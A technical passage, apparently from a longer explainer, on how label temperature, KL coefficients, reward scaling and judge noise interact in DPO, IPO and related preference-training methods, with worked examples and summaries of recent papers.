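Azar and colleagues' remedy is IPO, the variant of DPO with a squared loss. It maximizes the probability that the policy's response beats one from a fixed sampling policy, minus a KL penalty. They write the KL coefficient as τ, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes it as 1/β. With λ for the coefficient, the loss for a hard label is

$$\text{loss} = \left(\,[m(\text{chosen}) - m(\text{rejected})] - \frac{1}{2\lambda}\right)^2$$

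The target margin is finite even though the label is certain, and the KL coefficient λ again sets its size. At λ = 0.5 the target is 1, which multiplies the odds by 2.7, and at λ = 0.1 it is 5, which multiplies them by 148.

IPO makes the label temperature harder to convert, however. If a prompt has only two responses, the target margin for soft or sampled labels is

$$\frac{\sigma(\text{gap}/T) - \tfrac12}{\lambda}$$

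DPO's target is proportional to the gap, so changing β can compensate for a change in *T*. IPO's target follows the curve of the logistic function instead:

| *T* | λ × IPO target, gap of 1 | λ × IPO target, gap of 4 | Ratio in IPO | Ratio in DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hard labels) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | no finite target |
| 0.5 | 0.381 | 0.500 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.482 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 3.3 | 0.075 | 0.271 | 3.6 | 4 |

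Changing λ multiplies every target by the same number, so it can't change the ratio between two targets from 2.1 to 3.6. For IPO, *T* determines how much more a four-point win counts than a one-point win, even with unlimited data.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO's KL control can fail too. Like DPO, IPO controls only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. If those probabilities fall from 0.02 and 0.01 to 0.002 and 0.001, the ratio stays the same and neither loss changes, but a probability of 0.027 has moved to responses outside the pair. Those responses have few constraints on them, so many policies fit the data equally well, including some that are far from the reference model. Correcting β or λ for the label temperature can't prevent this drift.

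### Penalties on the size of the reward

Real reward models learn finite rewards even from hard labels, so something other than the loss must be limiting the rewards. Common causes are weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters towards zero, and early stopping. Both act on the size of the reward, so their effect is larger at some label temperatures than at others.

A reward model with a single parameter shows how. Let the reward be *w* times the judge score, and let every pair have scores of 8 and 6 and a soft label. Without a penalty, the best *w* is 1/*T*. Now add a ridge penalty of 0.05*w*², which is the simplest form of weight decay. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

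$$2\,\big[\sigma(2/T) - \sigma(2w)\big] = 0.1\,w$$

Suppose the engineer also converts the KL coefficient correctly, so that λ*T* is always 1. The odds should then be multiplied by e², or 7.4, at every temperature:

| *T* | *w* without the penalty | *w* with the penalty | Share kept | Factor on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 90% | 6.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 83% | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.23 | 61% | 3.4 |
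| 0.25 | 4 | 1.32 | 33% | 1.9 |

The lower the temperature, the further the policy falls short of the labels. Fitting a sharp label exactly requires a large *w*, which increases the penalty but improves the fit very little, because the logistic curve is almost flat near 1. Even hard labels produce a finite *w* here, about 1.32.

The logistic loss is part of the reason that changing *T* changes the policy even after λ is converted. If the reward model were fit to the score gap divided by *T* using squared error, the same ridge penalty would keep the same share of *w* at every temperature, and converting λ would keep the policy unchanged. With the logistic loss, one could choose a smaller penalty at low temperatures, but no single adjustment is right for every gap, because the logistic curve flattens sooner for wide gaps than for narrow ones as *T* falls.

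Early stopping works in the same direction, because a number of steps that is enough at one temperature can be too few at a lower one. If *w* starts at zero, the initial gradient has magnitude 2(σ(2/*T*) − 0.5), which never exceeds 1, but *w* has to reach 1/*T*, which grows without limit as *T* falls. With a learning rate of 0.01, plain gradient descent needs at least 102 steps to get there at *T* = 4, 131 at *T* = 1 and 400 at *T* = 0.25. These are minimums because the gradient shrinks as *w* approaches 1/*T*.

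Subtracting a constant from all the rewards for a prompt is harmless because it leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier pipelines did this to make the rewards average zero for each prompt. A centering *penalty*, however, can shrink the gaps. One version adds a small multiple of (*r*₁ + *r*₂)² to the loss for each pair. For scores of 9, 7 and 4 at *T* = 1, no constant makes all three pairwise sums zero, and the average squared sum is at least 4.2 if the gaps are correct. At *T* = 0.5 it is at least 16.9. Halving *T* therefore makes the minimum penalty on correct rewards four times as large, which strengthens the pressure in training to shrink them.

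### A sweep over the DPO coefficient

Kruzhilov found that the policy moved furthest from its reference model at an intermediate β, whereas in the usual account of DPO, a smaller β lets it move further. The experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, with a fixed learning rate and plain stochastic gradient descent. As β rose from 0.0005 to 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01, the KL divergence per token (a token is a word or part of one) went from 0.04 to 0.35, 0.83 and 0.54.

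The explanation is that β also affects the speed of training. If Δ is the policy's margin for a pair, *m*(chosen) − *m*(rejected), then the gradient of the loss with respect to Δ has size

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

At the start of training, Δ is zero and the gradient is β/2. Kruzhilov measured first-step gradients and found them proportional to β to within about 2%. A very small β therefore makes training very slow.

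To model the whole run, Kruzhilov assumes that training effectively stops once the gradient on a pair falls below some tolerance *c*, because noise and the limited number of steps swamp anything smaller. Setting the gradient equal to *c* gives the largest margin that training can reach:

$$\Delta_{\max} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{c} - 1\right)$$

If β is at most 2*c*, the gradient is below the tolerance from the start and the policy never changes. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, the reachable margin rises to a peak at β ≈ 4.6*c* and then declines, because a larger β makes the initial gradient larger but also makes it shrink faster as the margin grows.

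Kruzhilov also ran the sweep on a finer grid, where the peak fell between 0.0025 and 0.003. That implies a *c* of about 0.0006:

| β | Largest margin at *c* = 0.0006 | Mean margin measured | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.042 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.353 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.833 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 398 | 120 | 0.842 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.540 |
| 0.04 | 105 | 29 | 0.130 |
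| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.010 |

The formula roughly matches the rise and fall. It gives the maximum for one pair, so the averages should be lower, and over most of the range they are about 30% of it. But *c* comes from the same sweep, so the position of the peak is not an independent prediction. The policy also moved in the dead zone, where the formula predicts no movement. It moved further in KL at β = 0.001, which is inside that zone, than at β = 0.04.

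The effect of β depends heavily on the optimizer. Language models are commonly trained with AdamW, which divides each update by a running measure of the gradient's size, so a constant factor such as β largely cancels. Kruzhilov calculates that β cancels almost completely between 0.01 and 0.2, the standard range. In runs with AdamW on UltraFeedback, the policy trained normally with a β of 0.001 and stayed near the reference model only at values of a millionth or less. The peak at 0.0025 is therefore specific to one learning rate and a simple optimizer, and an engineer using AdamW with ordinary settings probably won't encounter it.

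#### Equal losses, different policies

Kruzhilov also found that comparing DPO runs by their loss can hide differences between the trained policies. The loss depends only on the product βΔ, so a small β with a large margin can give the same loss as a large β with a small margin. On UltraFeedback, one run used β = 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.001, and another used β = 0.02 with half that learning rate. Their final validation losses were 0.521 and 0.522, but their KL divergences per token were 0.81 and 0.28, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, differed by about 14 percentage points. In a similar comparison on HelpSteer3, the KL divergences differed by a factor of about 10.

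Kruzhilov suggests dividing the DPO loss by β and subtracting a constant so that it starts at zero. This keeps the minimum in the same place but removes β from the front of the gradient, so β and the learning rate no longer interfere with each other. With the learning rate adjusted to match, the new loss produced nearly the same policies as the old one, as expected. The new loss is easier to tune, and its values can be used to see how far each policy has moved.

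### Changing β is not the same as changing *T*

Kruzhilov's sweep changed β while the labels stayed the same, so it isn't a test of label temperature. The formula for the optimum can make the two look interchangeable, since it contains only their product. But they affect the speed of training in opposite ways. For scores of 8 and 6 and a soft label *q*, the starting gradient is β(*q* − 0.5):

| Setting | Label | Target margin | Starting gradient |
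|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1, *T* = 2 | 0.73 | 10 | 0.023 |
| β = 0.05, *T* = 2 | 0.73 | 20 | 0.012 |
| β = 0.1, *T* = 1 | 0.88 | 20 | 0.038 |

Halving either β or *T* doubles the target margin, but halving β also halves the initial gradient, while halving *T* increases it by about two-thirds. Both runs have the same optimum, but if training stops early, the run with the lower *T* will probably have moved further toward it. With hard labels, *T* drops out and β still controls the gradient, so the two settings are no longer related, even at the optimum.

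*T* also changes how many sampled labels favor the worse response, and no choice of β can correct those labels. Sweeping β alone therefore doesn't test the effect of label temperature. That would require sampling new labels from the same scores at each *T*, adjusting β to keep β*T* fixed, and retuning the learning rate.

### A sweep with fresh pairs

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, varied β while training a policy for creative writing with online DPO, in which the policy writes new responses for the judge to compare throughout the run. The judge compared each pair of stories in both orders. The pipeline discarded pairs on which the judge's verdicts canceled out and gave the rest hard labels. A larger "gold" judge, trained on Reddit votes, then rated the policy's stories on an Elo scale.

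Of the five β values tried (0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002), the smallest gave the best stories according to the gold judge. Among the checkpoints with KL measurements, the peak rating rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, while the recorded KL rose from 0.06 to 0.89. The one exception to the trend was β = 0.02, which did slightly better than 0.01. The KL values were smoothed, so they are only a rough guide to how far each policy moved.

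These results fit the usual account, in which a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model, and they show no sign of a dead zone. They don't contradict Kruzhilov, because where any peak falls depends on the optimizer and the learning rate. The best β was the lowest one tested, so an even smaller value might have done better or might have failed.

More movement was an improvement only by the gold judge's standards. Raychev and colleagues found in another experiment with the same kind of judge, at the default β of 0.02, that 94% of the policy's best-rated stories began with the same line. The sweep used hard labels throughout, so it can't show the effect of a different label temperature.

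### Steps that erase the scale

Some pipelines remove any overall scale from the rewards, so the label temperature matters less in them and the KL coefficient may not need converting.

**Best-of-*n* selection.** Keeping the highest-reward response out of *n* depends only on the order of the rewards, so their scale has no effect. The number of samples replaces the KL coefficient as the control on how far the output distribution moves from the reference model. The KL divergence between the two is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.2 for 500, whatever the rewards are. *T* can still affect which response is selected if it changes the reward model's mistakes.

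**Standardization.** The pipeline subtracts the average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Scores of 9, 7 and 4 become 1.14, 0.16 and −1.30. A reward model that has learned those scores divided by any *T* gives the same three numbers after standardization. Rewards are then measured in standard deviations, so a KL coefficient of λ is equivalent to a coefficient of λ times the standard deviation of the scores when rewards are measured in points.

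Dividing scores by their standard deviation makes the effective KL coefficient depend on the mix of responses instead of on *T*. For scores of 9, 7 and 4, the standard deviation is 2.05, so λ = 0.5 gives an effective coefficient of about 1 point. If the policy improves until typical scores are 9, 8 and 8, the standard deviation falls to 0.47 and the effective coefficient to 0.24. A one-point gap then multiplies the odds of the higher-scored response over the lower one by about 70, compared with 2.6 before. A pipeline that updates the standard deviation during training can loosen the KL constraint in this way without anyone changing a setting. Computing the standard deviation once, at the start of training, avoids the problem.

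**Group normalization in GRPO.** GRPO standardizes rewards within each prompt's group of responses, which almost entirely removes differences in scale between groups. Raychev and colleagues found this when they trained some of their judges with GRPO. A judge earned 1 for a correct verdict and another 1 if its majority verdict was correct in both orders of the pair. Every correct verdict in a group received the same bonus, so the group's rewards were either 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. Dividing by the standard deviation made these two cases almost identical, so the bonus had practically no effect.

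The cancellation is slightly imperfect because implementations add a small number ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. If ε is 0.0001 and a group's rewards have a standard deviation of 1 at *T* = 1, *T* would have to reach about 1,000 before ε reduced the training signal by 10%. Dividing by each group's standard deviation still gives every prompt a different scale, which has much the same effect as giving each prompt its own temperature.

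None of these steps can restore information lost in the labels. From 100 labels sampled at *T* = 10, a reward model should learn a two-point gap as 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.2. Rescaling enlarges the error along with the gap, so the reward gap used to train the policy has the right size but sometimes favors the response that the judge scored lower.

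## Whether one temperature can serve all pairs and judges

Dividing every score gap by the same *T* multiplies all the learned rewards by the same number, so their order and relative sizes don't change. If *T* varies from pair to pair, the rewards can come out in the wrong order, even with unlimited labels and even if the better response in every pair is more likely to be labeled as preferred.

### The cycle condition

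Thurstone's consistency check, in which the distances from A to B and from B to C must add up to the distance from A to C, also applies to a reward model. For three responses, the log-odds ℓ of the labels have to sum to zero around the loop:

$$\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA} = 0$$

Xing proves that some set of rewards reproduces all the label probabilities if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. A constant temperature *T* always meets this condition, because the score gaps around a loop sum to zero and still do when all are divided by the same number. If *T* differs from pair to pair, the sum is generally not zero.

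Xing's example has three responses whose true values are one point apart. Let the scores be 9, 8 and 7, and let the temperature differ between pairs:

| Pair | Gap | *T* | Log-odds | Label probability | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| A over C | 2 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Every majority is correct, but the log-odds around the loop sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2 instead of 0, so no set of rewards fits all three rows. The best fit gives A a reward of 0.98, B 1.11 and C 0, which ranks B first even though A is the best response.

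When all pairs appear equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks items by their average win rate. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40% against A but 88% against C, for an average of 64%. B ranks first because its comparisons with C happen to have the least noisy labels.

The result also depends on which pairs are in the dataset. If it contained only the comparisons with C, there would be no loop to check, and the model would fit the labels perfectly, with A 0.4 above C and B 2.0 above C. The order would still be wrong. Preference datasets rarely compare the same response more than once, so most have few loops, and a good fit is weak evidence that the order is right.

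More labels don't help either, because if each pair can have its own temperature, the three label probabilities in the table fit scores of 9, 8.9 and 1 as well as they fit 9, 8 and 7. Labels can also pass the cycle test and still produce bad rewards, because some biases cancel around a loop. For example, if raters give every concise answer the same bonus, the log-odds still sum to zero, and the reward model learns the bonus as if it were quality.

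### From human attention to judge scores

Xing's model concerns people, not AI judges, and its temperature rises when a difference is hard to notice.

Xing looked for loops that don't cancel in 15,001 human votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 74 pairs of language models. The part of the log-odds that no set of ratings could reproduce made up 4.2% of their sum of squares, compared with the 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (*p* = 0.008). The excess was largest for coding prompts. The effect is small, a loss of about 0.0013 bits per comparison after removing sampling noise. Pooling different prompts and voters can create the same pattern, so it isn't specific to attention.

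A synthetic pipeline that scores each response once and uses a constant *T* can't violate the cycle condition, because each response has a single number. The learned reward therefore reproduces the judge's order, and any distortion has to come from the way the scores relate to quality. Suppose the judge gives *k* points for each unit of quality. The log-odds are then

$$\frac{k \times \text{quality gap}}{T}$$

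so the temperature in units of quality is *T*/*k*. If *k* varies, the effect is the same as if *T* varied. What goes wrong depends on what *k* varies with.

If *k* varies by **prompt or domain** but is the same for all responses to a prompt, those responses are still ordered correctly, but the prompts no longer count equally. Suppose a judge gives 2 points per unit of quality on code and half a point on essays. At *T* = 1, a one-unit improvement is worth a reward of 2 on code and 0.5 on essays. With a KL coefficient of 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the better response by 55 on code and by 2.7 on essays. The policy therefore improves more on code, and less on essays, than the designer intended.

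Many pipelines average scores for several criteria, and *k*, the number of points a judge gives per unit of quality, can differ between them. Suppose one response is a unit better on accuracy and the other is a unit better on tone. The more accurate response wins if the judge gives 2 points per unit of accuracy and 1 per unit of tone, but loses if those numbers are swapped. Differences in *k* can therefore reverse the order of two responses to the same prompt. A test for preference loops would not catch this, because each response still has a single score. Adjusting *T* can't fix it either, because the pipeline applies *T* after averaging.

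True cycles become possible when the standard changes between comparisons. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues drew one of their 16 principles at random for each comparison, so A could be compared with B under one principle and with C under another. They found that this made the reward model more robust than using a single principle, so some inconsistency may be worth accepting. A judge that compares two responses directly can also produce cycles, because nothing forces its answers about different pairs to be consistent.

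### Testing whether two sources can share a scale

Market researchers faced this problem when they combined surveys. In *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, Swait and Louviere (1993) pointed out that two groups with identical tastes have different coefficients if one group chooses more noisily. Comparing the raw coefficients would wrongly suggest that the groups want different things. They proposed a test that gives one dataset an adjustable scale relative to the other.

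Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, set out a version of the procedure:

1. Fit a separate model to each dataset and add up the two log-likelihoods.
2. Fit one model to both, with the same coefficients and the same noise.
3. Fit one model to both, with the same coefficients but a free scale factor for one dataset.
4. For each combined model, double the shortfall in log-likelihood relative to the separate models. A value above the chi-squared threshold means that the combined model fits significantly worse.

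If the model from step 2 fails and the one from step 3 passes, researchers usually conclude that the two groups have the same tastes and differ only in noise.

Davis and colleagues show how this conclusion can be wrong. They simulated two groups of 5,000 people choosing among products with four attributes. The first group's true weights were 0.5, −0.5, 2 and −2. The second group's were 0, 0, 1 and −1, so it didn't care about the first two attributes, and its choices were noisier. The model with equal noise clearly failed, with a statistic of 24.2 against a threshold of 9.5. When the scale could differ between the groups, the statistic fell to 0.02 against a threshold of 7.8, and the test wrongly accepted that the groups had the same tastes, with a scale factor of 0.32 for the second.

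Davis and colleagues found a more extreme case in real survey data. Among 318 people who made choices about protecting shorebirds, they separated out 68 who seemed to have answered at random. These 68 could also be modeled as having the same preferences as everyone else, but only with a scale factor of 0.00000002. At that scale, the model predicts essentially random choices whatever the preferences are.

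The same test could check whether labels from two AI judges can go into one dataset. A failure would be informative, but a pass would mean little if one judge were much noisier, because noise can hide, for example, that a judge ignores accuracy. Davis and colleagues recommend reporting the scale factor and the rescaled coefficients for each group, which would make such cases easier to spot.

### Noisier or different

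Noise can also vary from person to person within a dataset. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, gave each person a multiplier that stretches or shrinks all of that person's weights together:

$$\text{weight} = \text{multiplier} \times (\text{average weight} + \text{personal deviation})$$

This is the simplest version of their model. The multiplier corresponds to 1/*T*, so a person with a small multiplier chooses almost at random. Fiebig and colleagues compared models with and without individual multipliers on ten datasets, covering choices from medical tests to pizza delivery. On every dataset, a model with individual multipliers did best on two criteria that penalize extra parameters. The multipliers accounted for more of the improvement in the four datasets on medical decisions and mobile phones than in the six on simpler purchases. They tentatively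 suggest that people differ more in how noisily they choose when the choices are complicated.

Hess and Train (2017) argue in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* that these models don't measure noise. Their example is people buying efficient appliances, who may get a rebate or a cheap loan. Suppose the weights people put on the two offers have a correlation of 0.3. Some people may respond to any kind of discount, which raises the correlation. Others may dislike borrowing and prefer rebates, which lowers it. Differences in noise between people also raise it, because they scale both weights up or down together, and the data show only the combined result of all three effects.

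Ten attributes have 45 correlations between their weights, and the usual form of the generalized model represents them all with one parameter. That parameter captures every source of correlation, whatever the analyst calls it. So the better fit on ten datasets is good evidence that people's weights tend to rise and fall together, but not that differences in noise are the cause.

Hess and Rose apply their version of this warning only to variation that can't be linked to anything observed. They don't object to a scale that depends on a recorded variable, though they advise care even then. A pipeline usually records which judge produced each label, so it can fit a separate temperature for each judge. But the fitted temperature may reflect more than noise, because a judge that gives every criterion less weight can't be distinguished from a noisier one.

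### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one pool

Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness. The two kinds of label had different noise. The human labels were individual crowdworkers' choices, while the AI labels were probabilities, which the researchers kept between 40% and 60% when the judge reasoned step by step.

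The noise in each kind of label should therefore set the exchange rate between the two goals. This is an inference from the formulas. Bai and colleagues don't discuss it, and they ran no experiment to measure it. Take a helpfulness difference on which crowdworkers agree 75% of the time. A reward model that fits those labels learns a gap of ln 3, or 1.10. For a clear difference in harmlessness, the gap depends on how the pipeline treats the judge's probability:

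| AI label for the more harmless response | Reward gap | Relative to the helpfulness gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 4.2 |

If one response is more helpful by this amount and the other is clearly more harmless, the more helpful one gets the higher reward in the top row. The more harmless one gets the higher reward in the other two rows. Harmlessness counts for about an eleventh as much in the top row as in the bottom row, even though the judge's assessment of the responses is the same.

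The relative weight of the two goals matters even when no response has to trade one for the other. Because the reinforcement learning used similar numbers of both kinds of prompts with the same settings, the policy probably moved further from its reference model on the kind with labels closer to 0 or 1.

The published results neither confirm nor rule this out. Without clamping, the trained models gave more extreme responses, as expected from the inference, but larger rewards could cause that without any change in the balance between goals. The model trained on clamped step-by-step labels seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on ordinary soft labels. If the soft labels were sharper, clamping alone should have made the model less harmless and more helpful. But step-by-step reasoning also made the judge more accurate, so this comparison doesn't isolate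 the effect of clamping.

Analyzing this pool can't show how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, because the source of the label and the goal change together. A small harmlessness gap could mean noisy labels or a low value placed on harmlessness. To measure the trade-off directly, the researchers would need people to choose between a more helpful response and a more harmless one.

### A temperature for each judge

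When several judges compare the same responses, their relative temperatures can be estimated without human labels. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, do this with a model they call BT-σ. Each response *i* has one value *q*ᵢ, each judge *k* has its own temperature *T*ₖ, and the judge's probability for the first response should be

$$P_k(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{q_i - q_j}{T_k}\right)$$

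Fitting estimates the values and temperatures together. If one judge's log-odds are twice another's on the same pairs, its temperature is half as high. Fitting can't determine the temperature of a single judge, and even with many judges it determines only the ratios between temperatures, so someone still has to set the overall scale.

Qian and colleagues tested the method with eight small open-weight judges on two collections of text with human scores. SummEval has 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles, and Topical-Chat has six replies to each of 60 conversations. For comparison, they also fitted a temperature for each judge and criterion to human judgments. These supervised temperatures had an unfair advantage, since the same human judgments served for fitting and testing. The table gives the rank correlation with human scores, times 100, averaged over four criteria:

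| Method | Human labels needed | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the judges' probabilities | No | 45.2 | 54.6 |
| Bradley-Terry, hard labels | No | 47.3 | 57.3 |
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels, one temperature | No | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Supervised temperatures | Yes | 50.2 | 58.4 |
| BT-σ, soft labels | No | 50.5 | 59.8 |
| BT-σ, hard labels | No | 48.3 | 60.2 |

Giving each judge its own temperature added about one point, and learning the temperatures from the comparisons worked at least as well as fitting them to human labels. On SummEval, though, the best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, scored 50.4, about the same as all eight judges together, so much of the benefit of BT-σ may come from giving less weight to the weak judges.

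The learned temperatures mostly reflect consistency. Qian and colleagues counted how often each judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. On SummEval, the learned slope 1/*T*ₖ had a correlation of 0.90 with freedom from such cycles and 0.72 with the judge's agreement with people. A judge that always prefers the longer response is perfectly consistent, so if most of the jury shares that bias, BT-σ will keep it. Kargi and Salinas needed human votes to find their judges' slopes, but human votes can reveal a shared bias that can't be detected from agreement among judges.

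The method requires judges that evaluate some of the same pairs, and access to the judges' answer probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Qian and colleagues only ranked existing texts, so the method's effect on a trained policy is unknown.

### A coefficient for each pair

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP2DPO*, leave the labels hard and vary the DPO coefficient instead. Three AI models read each of 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs and rated, from 0 to 1, how large the difference was and how confident they were that the preferred response deserved to win. The product of the two ratings sets the coefficient:

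$$\beta_i = 0.03 + 0.27 \times \text{size} \times \text{confidence}$$

A serious factual error with a size of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 gets a β of 0.22. A minor difference in style with a size of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.5 gets a β of 0.057. These values are meant to give the factual error more influence on training.

At the start of training, the factual-error pair's larger β makes its gradient about four times that of the style pair. But a larger β also makes the gradient shrink sooner, as in Kruzhilov's analysis of a single β. He and colleagues prove that, for this reason, giving each pair its own β isn't equivalent to multiplying each pair's loss by a weight. By the time both pairs have a log-probability margin of 20, the style pair's gradient is more than five times that of the factual-error pair.

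He and colleagues trained four models and measured their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length:

| Model | Before training | Random β per pair | Best single β | SP2DPO, all annotators | SP2DPO, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.8% | 6.0% | 7.5% | 6.8% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.0% | 39.4% | 41.1% | 41.0% | 42.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 13.7% | not reported | 32.6% | not reported | 31.2% |
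| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.7% | 32.0% | 34.8% | 34.2% | 34.2% |

The ratings contain useful information, because they did better than random coefficients in all three comparisons. But with all the annotators combined, SP2DPO fell slightly short of the best single β found by ordinary tuning on each of the three models reported. The last column looks better partly because He and colleagues picked the best of many combinations of annotator and prompt, whereas the single β was the best of only three values. In practice, SP2DPO's advantage is that it doesn't require a new search for each model.

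SP2DPO doesn't need human labels or overlapping pairs, but it relies on an assumed conversion from ratings to coefficients. Its designers chose the range from 0.03 to 0.3.

### Weights that sum to one

Fixing the size of the weights is another way to make a temperature identifiable. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to personalize a model from a user's choices between pairs of outputs. The method scores each output on several qualities, such as accuracy and brevity, and infers how much weight the user gives each one. The weights can't be negative and must sum to one.

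Suppose a user's choices imply that each unit of accuracy adds 3 to the log-odds of choosing a response and each unit of brevity adds 1. Without a constraint on the weights, they could be 3 and 1 at a temperature of 1, or 6 and 2 at a temperature of 2. If the weights must sum to one, they have to be 0.75 and 0.25, so the temperature is 0.25. The constraint sets the unit by convention, much as Thurstone did when he set one specimen's dispersion to one. Under this constraint, a user who cares twice as much about everything has the same weights but half the temperature.

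Shen and colleagues first standardize each quality so that its units don't affect the weights. They then divide all the differences within a pair by the largest one. This second step gives each pair its own temperature. A pair that differs only in accuracy gets the same choice probability whether the difference is 0.1 or 3. Three outputs that differ only in accuracy would therefore violate the cycle condition, because the log-odds of choosing the more accurate output would be the same for all three pairs. This scaling may do little harm when estimating a few weights, but it would be a poor way to make labels for a reward model.

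The inferred weights then determine how to blend the parameters of several expert models, each trained to improve one quality. With 100 choices from each simulated user, the personalized blends beat an equal blend in 91.7% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories. These results show that the weights are useful, but they are weaker evidence about the temperature because the blend doesn't use it.

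Shen and colleagues also checked their uncertainty estimates in simulations. Intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 88.9% of the time with 10 choices and 89.2% with 25. But these intervals are for the weights scaled by the temperature, and the simulated users followed the method's own assumptions, so the simulations don't test whether the method can separate the weights from the temperature in real people.

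### Several orderings and a coin flip

All these remedies assume that each judge has one underlying ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested that assumption on seven open-weight models. The models repeatedly chose between 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording and the order of the options.

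Suppose a model prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. If it has a single ranking with the same noise for every item, it should prefer A to C at least 80% of the time, whatever the shape of the noise. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, and they still broke it when the wording and order stayed fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

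Chawla and colleagues explain this with a mixture. On each question, the model uses one of several rankings, drawn at random, and sometimes ignores them all and flips a coin:

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\right]$$

Here π is how often the model uses ranking *k*, θ is an item's value in that ranking, and α is the coin-flip rate.

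No single *T* can reproduce either part. For example, three rankings might each be used a third of the time: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but overall A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability two-thirds. No set of scores can produce this cycle at any temperature.

A single temperature cannot reproduce the coin flip either, because the coin flip caps the label probability. With a coin-flip rate of 20% and *T* = 1, a gap of one point gives a probability of 0.68 and a gap of six gives 0.90. Without the coin flip, *T* would have to be 1.3 to match the first probability and 2.8 to match the second. A coin-flip rate of 20% is the same as a constant flip rate of 10%, so a pipeline could represent it with one extra parameter in its label formula.

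In 19 of 28 combinations of model and task, the fit used more than one ranking. The mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. The multiple rankings seem to reflect different values in some cases and confusion in others. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver's population third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Averaging the rankings might be reasonable for jokes, but for Denver's population it would mix a bad guess with a better one.

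The exact number of rankings is less certain. Chawla and colleagues allowed at most five, and in their simulations the method recovered up to four reliably but did worse with five. Some of the fitted counts are close to five. Noise that is correlated across comparisons could also look like several rankings. In the combinations where one ranking was enough, the mixture can't explain the inconsistencies that the earlier test detected.

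The method doesn't need human labels, but it needs many repeated answers on overlapping pairs, which a dataset with one label per pair lacks. It also relies on assumptions about how the rankings are distributed. The experiment used forced choices, so it's unclear whether a judge that scores responses from 1 to 10 switches between rankings in the same way.
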